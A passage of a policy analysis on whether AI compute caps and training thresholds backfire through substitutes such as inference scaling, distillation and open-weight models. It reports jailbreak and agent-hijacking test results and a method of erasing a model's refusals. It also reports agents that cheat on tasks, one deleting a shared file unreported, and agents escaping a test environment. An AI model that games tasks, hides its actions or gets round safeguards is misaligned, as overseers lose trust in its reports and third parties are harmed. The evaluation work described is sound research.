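Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference compute. This is between the two columns, but may be beyond the point where gains level off. Getting past that point takes substantial research, though companies are making progress. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

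Longer running time helps most with problems that have many steps or an answer that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. It helps less with tasks that people do by intuition, and it can't supply facts the model never learned.

Running a model for longer also uses extra compute on every answer, whereas training uses compute only once. Suppose a developer cuts its training compute from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, saving 9 × 10^24. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens from a model with 50 billion parameters takes about 10^14 FLOP. If the model has to work 100 times as long to make up for the smaller training run, each answer takes about 10^16 FLOP, and about 900 million answers use up the saving. A service with 100 million users would reach that number once each user had asked nine questions.

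A company with a mass-market product therefore has little reason to avoid a training threshold this way. The method suits someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks. Ord gives the search for information about chemical or biological weapons as an example.

### What this does to thresholds and chip limits

The EU, California and New York laws count only the computing power used in training, so a model that gains its ability by running longer can stay below their thresholds. Ansari considers inference the loophole that researchers have identified most clearly and lawmakers have addressed least. It is hard to close partly because a developer can't know in advance how long customers will run the finished model.

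The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to account for inference compute when they assess risks. This improves risk assessments for models above 10^25 FLOP, but it doesn't cover a model below that threshold that becomes just as capable by running longer.

Ord discusses adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to use a lot of inference. That would close much of the gap, but training models to reason at length is now normal practice, so the lower threshold would in effect become the main one. The other option is to test what models can do when given ample running time. The Commission could do this under its existing power to designate models, while California would need a new law.

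Ord does not recommend giving up training thresholds. Models trained with more compute also improve when they run longer, so the most capable models will probably still be above the threshold. Thresholds become less reliable for identifying every dangerous model, but they remain useful for finding the most capable ones.

Chip limits still constrain longer running time, because it requires more chips or more hours on the same ones. A country that is short of chips can't escape the shortage by moving compute from training to inference. But inference doesn't need one huge data centre, so a company can spread it over many sites and suppliers. Ord expects this to make export controls and the monitoring of large data centres less effective.

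Governments could regulate inference directly, for instance by requiring cloud companies to keep records of who runs which model. Ansari assesses 20 such measures and finds that 15 could use technology already on the market. None of them would be adequate against a technically advanced state that runs the models itself.

### When a model becomes its own teacher

A developer can combine longer running time with distillation in a process called iterated distillation and amplification. The developer runs its model for a long time on many problems, keeps the best results, and trains a new model to produce results of that quality quickly. The new model then runs for a long time on harder problems, and the cycle repeats. The developer doesn't need to copy a rival's stronger model, because its own model produces better results when it runs longer. This process is therefore the main exception to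 the rule that slowing the leaders also slows the followers.

The process has worked very well in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero began with no knowledge of strategy and played 25,000 games against itself in each cycle, searching through thousands of continuations before every move. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to zero against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It eventually reached a rating of 5,185, while the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, which is still a professional level.

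The rules of Go determine who has won, but few real-world tasks have such a clear result. Ord cites reports that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3, but considers it unclear whether repeating this process would improve language models very much. The gains might soon level off, or each cycle might need a larger model than the last.

A recent experiment suggests a need for larger models. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers let a teacher make more and more calls to a model for each problem, then trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on the results. The teacher improved with almost every increase in calls, but the student showed no clear trend. More examples and longer training didn't bring the student up to the teacher's level, and adjusting more of its parameters helped only a little. A student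 with 4 billion parameters did overtake the teacher.

If large models behave the same way, a developer that stays under a compute cap could use this method for a while but would eventually need a bigger model, which takes more compute to train. The EU's total would also include the compute used to produce the training data. Ord warns that a company could still go through many cycles in private, because he reads the EU's threshold as requiring oversight only once a model is on the market. Ansari cites Pistillo, who reads the Act as also covering most AI systems that companies use internally.

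## Are the substitutes riskier?

Training a model with less compute doesn't by itself make it more dangerous. A tighter cap raises overall risk only if the substitutes add enough risk per unit of capability to outweigh the reduction in risk from the capability developers lose. Capability determines how much harm a model could do. Safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, limit how much of that harm users can cause. Risk also depends on whether anyone outside the company can test the model and whether anyone can withdraw it when a problem appears.

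A model can be riskier on one of these properties and safer on another. For example, a Chinese model that anyone can download may be weaker than the best American models and easier to misuse, but also easier for outsiders to test. Most of the published tests compare Chinese and American developers, which is only a rough stand-in for comparing less governed developers with more governed ones.

### How well the safeguards hold

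CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, found the widest gap in September 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. In tests that used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

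CAISI also tried to hijack agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on leading American models. The hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords in a simulated environment.

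Newer Chinese models do better than DeepSeek's, for which the ratio of 94 to 8 would suggest that misuse is almost 12 times as likely. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) described the model's safeguards as mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked, but attacks that CAISI's software tailored to the model did. The tailored attacks succeeded sooner than they did against American models but later than against other open-weight models.

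The weaknesses appeared when a request didn't sound malicious. On ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 never refused. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with extra programs called classifiers that block dangerous requests. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without classifiers, as any company that downloads the model could. This is a fair test of what an attacker would face, but part of the difference comes from the classifiers, so it doesn't reliably show whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully.

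*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of the Moonshot model's ability to attack computer systems, had a similar result. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

American models differ a great deal in how well their safeguards resist misuse. The research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four of them. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. All four developers operate under the same European and Californian laws, so those laws can't explain the difference.

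Even good safeguards are more likely to fail when an attacker keeps trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an American security company, puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with biological weapons at 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 77% for Astra and 96% for Neon. A company can notice such a user and close the account well before the fiftieth attempt, but nobody can cut off a user who has downloaded the model.

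### Agents that cheat

Gray Swan's tracker also covers reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing the job properly. This is an early sign of loss of control. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

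Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. The share of runs in which the agent cheated varied enormously:

| Model | Weights | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6–44.1% |
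| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

xAI and Google, both large American companies, had the two worst results. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot and Nvidia, which is also American, were also near the bottom. Replacing GPT-6.2 Astra with the worst of the open-weight models would multiply the rate of cheating by 55, but replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with the best of them would cut it by almost three-quarters.

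The ranking changes again when models are tested for resistance to hijacking. According to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a series of 15 attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% of the time against Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Open-weight models did much worse than closed ones on this test, and the worst result came from a model made by an American company, Nvidia.

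The exact figures deserve some caution. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of models with similar scores means little. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

It is also uncertain how much minor cheating matters. The usual reason for concern is the one in the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Faisal mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. In July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to fool the scorer of a cybersecurity test. The rules cover OpenAI, whose later model cheats least.

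### Distillation, compression and open weights

If a developer distils only a teacher model's answers about mathematics and programming, the student model's training examples contain few refusals, so it has little chance to learn to refuse. The student also cannot copy the teacher's classifiers, because they are separate programs. Anthropic argues on these grounds that models distilled from Claude without permission are unlikely to keep its safeguards.

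Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were less safe than the safety-trained models they started from. Distillation may not be the specific cause, though. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that further training on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken refusals. They also broke down GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by training it on just ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. A developer who distils a model can restore the refusals with more safety training, but has to choose to do so.

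Compression, which makes a model cheaper to run, does less damage when it is moderate. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) found that storing each parameter in four bits left a model about as trustworthy as before, while using three bits or removing half of the parameters made it clearly less trustworthy. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed eight-bit version because Z.ai seems to do the same for its customers. It checked that compression hadn't lowered the model's test scores, but didn't compare refusals before and after.

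Releasing the weights matters more than either, because anyone who has them can remove the refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal in 13 open models depended on a single pattern in each model's internal activity. Erasing that pattern stopped the model from refusing harmful requests and left its other abilities almost intact. CAISI therefore treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

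A skilled attacker can remove the refusals from a downloaded model, so a model with good refusals is hardly safer in their hands than one with poor refusals. Any safeguards a student model loses through distillation therefore matter mainly if its developer keeps the weights closed, or if the people who might misuse it don't know how to remove refusals.

Open weights make a model easier to inspect. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, tested it without going through Z.ai's service, and published its assessment about three weeks after the release. It had less freedom with Kimi K3, which it tested before Moonshot released the weights. TechInformed reports that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests CAISI and a second agency could run.

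An open model is harder to withdraw than a closed one. If a tester discovers a dangerous flaw after release, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall (2026) says the spread of Chinese open-weight models shows the limits of safeguards that only the developer controls. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use these models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

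### Safety practices inside and outside the rules

Testing before release can lead a developer to fix safety weaknesses, as it did with OpenAI's latest flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release, including a version without biological safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with its classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of dangerous biological orders. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every one. The classifiers had blocked these requests throughout, so the fix strengthened a second safeguard, the model's own refusals.

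Z.ai published results for GLM-5.2's coding ability but none for its cyber abilities, its resistance to hijacking or its safeguards, according to CAISI. Z.ai was among the companies that promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework. California's requirement to publish one wouldn't apply to Z.ai even if the company were based there, because its 2025 revenue, which CAISI puts at $105 million, was well below the law's $500 million cut-off.

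Foreign governments tested Moonshot's model before the weights came out and found that its safeguards didn't prevent offensive use. Moonshot released the weights anyway. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in Europe, including a Chinese one, and its exemption for open models doesn't cover those with systemic risk. But the Act would be difficult to enforce against a company with no European office.

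Chinese developers are regulated too. Under China's Interim Measures of 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical document requires the model to refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it ought to refuse. Those questions mostly concern political, illegal or discriminatory content. The measures don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China.

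Test results fit what these rules require. CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% when asked in English. Moonshot seems able to shape what a model will say when the law demands it. English requests for help with cyberattacks have so far received less attention.

Chinese researchers also study the dangers that worry Western regulators. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests models for cyber offence, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. This laboratory research doesn't bind developers such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, though binding rules may follow. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that analysts think Beijing may soon change its approach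 to open weights as Chinese models near the frontier.

The substitutes are therefore "less governed" with respect to the dangers that compute limits target, though that could change. An opinion article in Just Security goes further, claiming that no Chinese model would come close to passing a common standard for jailbreaks, hijacking and hidden backdoors. That claim is too broad, because GLM-5.2 resists public hijacking attacks. The tracker also suggests that several American models would fail such a standard.

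### How much a weaker model reduces the danger

The best reason to doubt that substitutes are riskier is that they are usually less capable. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It rated models by which test questions they could answer, much as examiners compare students who have sat different exams. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, compared with 1,260 for GPT-5.5. Since every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, DeepSeek's model would solve only about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving.

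Later estimates of the lag are shorter. CAISI rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, equal to an American model from December 2025 overall, a lag of about six months, and to one from February 2026 on cyber tasks, a lag of about four. A report by the Center for a New American Security, translated in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), estimates that China is 3 to 12 months behind. Epoch AI's average of four months for open-weight models is at the lower end of that range.

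Developers' own figures tend to be more flattering. DeepSeek's figures implied that V4 Pro lagged by about two months. CAISI found a longer lag, partly by using private tests that no developer could have trained for, and it chose its tests before seeing the results. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, that the model might rival the best American systems. The British and American testers then found Kimi K3 well behind those systems on cyberattacks, though ahead of GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation, since a copied model can score well on familiar tests without matching the original's depth of ability.

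Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as finding a larger gap on broader tasks than on narrow cyber tasks. But test scores can overstate a model's ability if it cheats, and UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests.

The lost capability is already part of the leakage rate, so it should lower relative risk only if harm rises faster than capability. For example, if harm grows with the square of capability, a substitute with 80% of the capability does 64% of the harm, or 80% as much harm per unit of capability.

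A lag also gives software companies time to find and fix flaws with the best models before attackers have a model of similar strength. The institute warns, in Clark's account, that this time is short. But some harms may not need the latest models. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, scored 38.6% on a test of practical virology, against a human average of 22.6%, according to Huxiu. If a model that old can already give meaningful help, a lag of a few months offers little protection against such harms.

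### How large is the relative risk?

The safety tests compare one developer with another, but relative risk depends on what changes when a limit pushes someone to a substitute. When DeepSeek switches from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, the relative risk is close to 1, even if its safeguards are much worse than OpenAI's, because the developer and the law stay the same. DeepSeek would probably release its model weights either way, since the House committee describes open release as a deliberate, state-backed strategy.

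A developer that trims its training to escape a reporting threshold is also still the same company, but it may drop the tests and safeguards that the law required. If those had prevented a tenth of the model's risk, the relative risk without them is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. If they had prevented a third, it is 1.5. Nobody has measured the share. Developers under the same laws differ widely, which suggests that companies' own choices matter more than their legal duties.

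The ratio is likely to be highest when a limit on closed American models leads people to use open-weight models instead. Assume that the open model has no working safeguards and is otherwise as risky as the closed one. Let m be the share of an unprotected model's risk that comes from misuse, and e the share of that misuse that the closed model's safeguards prevent. Then

relative risk = 1 ÷ (1 − m × e)

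| Share of risk from misuse | Safeguards prevent half of misuse | Safeguards prevent 90% of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 |

The left-hand column is probably more realistic over several years. A closed model's safeguards prevent harm only while nobody can get the same help elsewhere, and an open model of similar ability currently appears within about four to eight months.

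Open-weight models may also be more likely to act against their users' instructions. In Gray Swan's tests, they cheated roughly twice as often as the Gemini 4 models. If their non-misuse risk were also twice as high, the largest figure in the table would rise from 3.6 to 4.3, and the middle figure on the right from 1.8 to 2.7. Comparing them with GPT-6.2 Astra instead would raise both figures much further, while comparing them with Gemini 3.8 Flash would lower both.

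A defensible range for relative risk is therefore roughly 1 to 4. Switching chips belongs at the bottom of the range, trimming training runs falls between 1 and 1.5, and moving from well-protected closed models to open ones belongs at the top. The range depends on assumed values of m and e, because the tests measure how often safeguards fail, not how much harm follows. If open models were no riskier in other ways, the ratio could exceed 4 only if a closed model's safeguards prevented more than three-quarters of the total risk it would otherwise pose. That total includes military uses and accidents, which refusals do little to stop.

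## Proposals to forbid training above a ceiling

If substitutes are at most about four times as risky as what they replace, a compute cap raises total risk only if they replace more than a quarter of the activity it stops. Nobody can measure that share, because no government has enacted a cap. But the people who propose caps expect developers to look for substitutes, and they have designed much of their proposals to prevent substitution.

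*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name a ceiling. The ceiling is 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another, and 10^27 in those by Miotti and by Aguirre. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of used 5 × 10^26. Miotti and Aguirre would also limit how fast a group of linked chips may compute, which can restrict training more than the ceiling does. At Miotti's limit of 10^19 operations per second, a developer would need more than three years to reach 10^27.

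### A treaty that also restricts research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the lowest ceiling, and a draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, could cause human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents its creation, for decades if necessary.

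Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and training data, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ceiling is low by today's standards, since training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that before training. They chose a low ceiling to leave a margin for error and for better training methods.

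Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for needing approval, and two years to reach 10^24, the threshold for a ban. The owner of a small cluster could therefore carry out a run that needs approval without inspectors noticing, but a banned run would take too long to be practical.

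The treaty deals with most of the known substitutes, some better than others:

| Substitute | What the treaty does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Restricts research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train | Methods that a small group finds in secret |
| Further training of existing models | Bans more than 10^23 FLOP of it | Distillation and other small runs |
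| Other chips | Monitors chip factories and restricts research on better AI chips | Small clusters of existing chips |
| Training in countries that haven't signed | Denies them AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Chips they already have |
| Longer running time | Monitors large clusters but lets existing models run | Most of the gain |

Distillation is a large loophole. In the earlier example with DeepSeek-R1, training the student on the teacher's answers took about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/300 of the monitoring threshold, so a developer could do it without telling anyone. But distillation mostly spreads abilities that some model already has, so it wouldn't bring superintelligence much closer.

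Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they don't think a ceiling would last without it. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so the clusters inspectors have to find shrink at the same rate. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' worth of ordinary progress. They also worry about a new kind of AI that never needed much compute.

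Without limits on research, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match today's largest known run in less than six years at the threefold rate, and sooner on the higher estimates. Methods that help only in larger runs would delay this.

Inspectors would enforce the limits on research by allowing only approved techniques in runs above 10^22 FLOP, so a new method would be evidence of a violation. Governments would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. They concede that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI unnoticed. The restrictions would therefore work best against large companies improving today's methods, which would otherwise account for most of the leakage.

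### What would make a cap unworkable

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks what could make a treaty like this impossible to enforce. Barnett, who is also one of the treaty's authors, lists 15 developments and rates how hard each would be to undo. Governments could reverse a refusal to admit inspectors, or a reluctance to punish violations. Untracked chips and failed research restrictions would be difficult to put right. Barnett rates five developments as almost impossible to reverse:

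- better training methods
- new kinds of AI, including models that gain a lot from longer running time
- the training of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of a model that can copy itself and keep running without human help

A dangerous model is hard to contain once it has been trained. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, and a country has no known way to prove that it has deleted every copy. A cap on training does nothing about a model that already exists, so governments would have to control who runs it, even on small clusters.

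Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can do enough AI research to help create a directly harmful successor. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models probably couldn't contribute much to such research. That is much less certain now that OpenAI devotes so much more of its research compute to coding by AI. If current models already meet Barnett's definition, one of the irreversible developments has happened, and a cap on training would no longer be enough by itself.

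Most of Barnett's 15 developments would make a cap fail without making it backfire. One exception is stockpiling, since governments that expect a cap might buy chips and hide them. Barnett recommends tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated now, before anyone has agreed to a cap. These measures would make hoarding harder and cost little compared with a cap.

### How a cap could raise risk

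The most familiar objection is that development would move to countries that don't sign. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but neither country enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Neither government could then inspect the leading developers.

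The proposals would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty, to give those countries a reason to join. If that failed, members could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, disrupt the training project. Withholding new chips is plausible because so few factories can make them, but chips that people already own are harder to control.

Plan A, proposed by Larsen and colleagues in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), faces the same problem. It recommends an American–Chinese deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen describes the aim as spreading development over perhaps a decade, when it might otherwise take a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives the authors' estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. They argue in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that a secret project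 would struggle to stay hidden and would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal.

If harm rose in proportion to compute, a leakage rate of 1.5% would be harmless unless the secret work was more than 67 times as risky. But people who propose caps mainly fear a disaster caused by a single project, so the share of compute that escapes the cap matters less than whether it is enough for that project. A mostly favourable review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, points out that the case it examines depends on uncertain guesses about how much compute such a project would need. The amount needed will fall as methods improve.

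A different objection is that chips and ideas would pile up while a deal held, then cause a sudden jump when it ended. Researchers call this an overhang. Tom Davidson puts numbers on it in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A would hold back software while the supply of chips kept growing. Davidson expects about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors. Davidson uses the plan's own estimate that ten times the compute makes such an explosion about five times as fast:

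- 100 times the compute: 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast
- 10,000 times the compute: 25 × 25 = 625 times as fast

An explosion that would otherwise have lasted a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. The prospect of such a fast explosion also makes the deal less stable, because each side has to worry that the other will start first.

Whether this makes a deal harmful depends on how likely it is to collapse. Let n be the risk of catastrophe without a deal, h the risk if a deal holds and c the risk if it collapses. If c is greater than h, the deal raises risk when

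chance of collapse > (n − h) ÷ (c − h)

Suppose the risk is 10% without a deal, 2% if a deal holds and 30% if it collapses. The deal does harm if the chance of collapse is above about 29%. For someone who puts the three risks at 50%, 10% and 60%, the deal does harm only if that chance is above 80%. Forethought accepts this point and calls the overhang a small drawback for people who are already very pessimistic.

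The review of Plan A replies that speed may not be the main cause of risk. Researchers would use the delay to learn how to control AI, and an explosion wouldn't automatically run at its maximum speed. If those lessons brought c below n, the deal would lower risk however likely it was to collapse. *Additional research for Plan A*, by one of Plan A's authors, makes the more practical suggestion of limiting compute instead of algorithms, which would leave fewer spare chips and be easier to enforce.

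The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues partly does this, because it lets its governing council limit yearly chip production. Its research restrictions also stop ideas from accumulating. But existing chips would keep running existing models, so a country that left the treaty would have plenty of hardware ready. Scher and colleagues considered having every chip destroyed, after which a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided that the world would lose too much useful AI.

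The remaining objection is that a cap would push developers towards methods that are harder to monitor. In a 2025 study, Barnett expected some researchers under a strict cap to turn to smaller systems. Scher and colleagues warn that a ban covering only today's machine learning would encourage new kinds of AI that fall outside its definitions, so they define AI broadly. The review of Plan A predicts that more projects would be run in secret under Plan S, a stricter alternative that would stop nearly all AI development. It also argues that slowing progress tenfold would require intrusive surveillance.

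Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, identify a risk in letting one approved laboratory continue while everyone else stops. Its researchers would look for safer designs that need smaller models. If their methods became public, someone could apply them to the largest models and make them far more capable. Leakage could then exceed 100%. Hausenloy and colleagues propose vetting research before the laboratory shares it, even with scientists in member countries.

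### Permits that developers can trade

A cap can set different limits for different developers. A government could fix a total amount of computing power and let developers buy and sell shares of it, as companies do with emission allowances in the EU's carbon market.

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, proposes such a market for high-stakes training runs. Independent testers would assess each developer's safeguards, and the result would change how many permits it needs:

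permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier

Suppose permits for 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million at a multiplier of 1. A careful developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would pay $80 million, and a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 would pay $150 million. The careful developer would pay $70 million less than the careless one for each run of that size. This is an advantage over an ordinary cap because developers can comply by becoming safer.

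But the careless developer would also gain more by leaving the scheme, since it would save $150 million and the careful one only $80 million. Riskier developers would therefore be more likely to leave, which raises the relative risk of the training that moves outside the scheme. Christoph wants random audits and rising penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion, but admits that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold. Regulators could use signs of capability as well as FLOP to decide which runs are high-stakes, so the scheme might cover some efficient models, though it doesn't cover longer running time.

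*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes limiting inference but not training. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses around 10^27 FLOP a year to answer questions, about twice as much as the largest known training run used. They want to cut energy use and help smaller companies compete. They would give allowances away to prevent "AI leakage", in which companies move to countries with laxer rules.

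Carbon markets usually base free allowances on output and a standard of efficiency. If an AI scheme did the same with a standard of 8 × 10^14 FLOP per answer, a company that needed only 6 × 10^14 could sell a quarter of its allowances. It would lose that income if it left, so free allowances should reduce leakage. However, the scheme prices only compute, so help with a cyberattack would be priced the same as help with a recipe that used as much compute. It also rewards efficiency, which Bornstein and Bedi admire in DeepSeek. For people who want to stop dangerous training, this is a problem because more efficient AI is one of the main substitutes for compute. Reducing the compute needed per answer would also make it easier to improve a weak model by running it for longer.

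Plan A's permits cover robots and computing hardware, whether the hardware is used for training or inference. The United States and China would limit growth in production to fourfold a year, and the American cap would be 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Rodriguez and Cox explain that proceeds from the permits would pay a dividend to citizens, most of whom would no longer have jobs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) discusses compute permits as a way of sharing income. In its model, the owners of compute and robots eventually receive nearly all income.

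These permits also price compute rather than risk, and the plan relies on monitoring to keep development safe. Since the permits apply to hardware, a company can't avoid them by switching from training to inference. They don't initially cover consumer chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a secret project would need something like 5–10% of the world's computers, which no government could gather unnoticed. If production of consumer chips seemed likely to double, Plan A would extend permits to them or have manufacturers redesign them so they can't train AI.

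Plan A would make companies publish their algorithms so that nobody gains by racing to find better ones. This is the plan's weak point, because any secret project could read them too.

### Choosing between remedies

The remedies for substitution act on different parts of the backfire conditions. For a cap, these parts are the leakage rate, L, and the relative risk, k. For a reporting threshold, they are the share of developers who switch, s, and the risk that switching adds, d.

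| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the substitute | Lowers L or s | More surveillance, and the next substitute may be riskier |
| Lowering the number as methods improve | Restores the size of the cut, but not L or k | More developers come under the rule each year |
| Adding capability tests | Lowers k or d | Tests can miss unknown dangers |
| Regulating the developer | Lowers k or d | New, small and foreign developers may escape |

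Suppose 40% of the capped activity shifts to substitutes that the cap doesn't cover, and these are three times as risky. L × k is then 1.2, and because this is above 1, the cap increases total risk. Extending the cap to enough substitutes to halve the leakage would lower L × k to 0.6. Testing the substitutes might reduce their relative risk to 2, which would lower it to 0.8. Lowering the ceiling would leave L × k at 1.2 but apply it to more activity, so the harm would grow. A government should therefore find out whether a cap is backfiring before it lowers the ceiling.

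Even when a cap isn't backfiring, it needs regular adjustment. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that an expert panel revise the ceiling with the help of broad ability tests. If a score that used to take 10^25 FLOP of training now takes 2 × 10^24, the panel could lower the ceiling to a fifth of its previous level. The treaty by Scher and colleagues lets its technical director change the ceiling immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days the United States and China must both agree.

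Lowering the ceiling can't replace limits on research for long. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a ceiling that starts at 10^24 FLOP has to fall to about 4 × 10^21 within five years. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored, could do that much computation in three days. Governments would then have to track much smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Tracking would be harder still if developers spread training across many small clusters.

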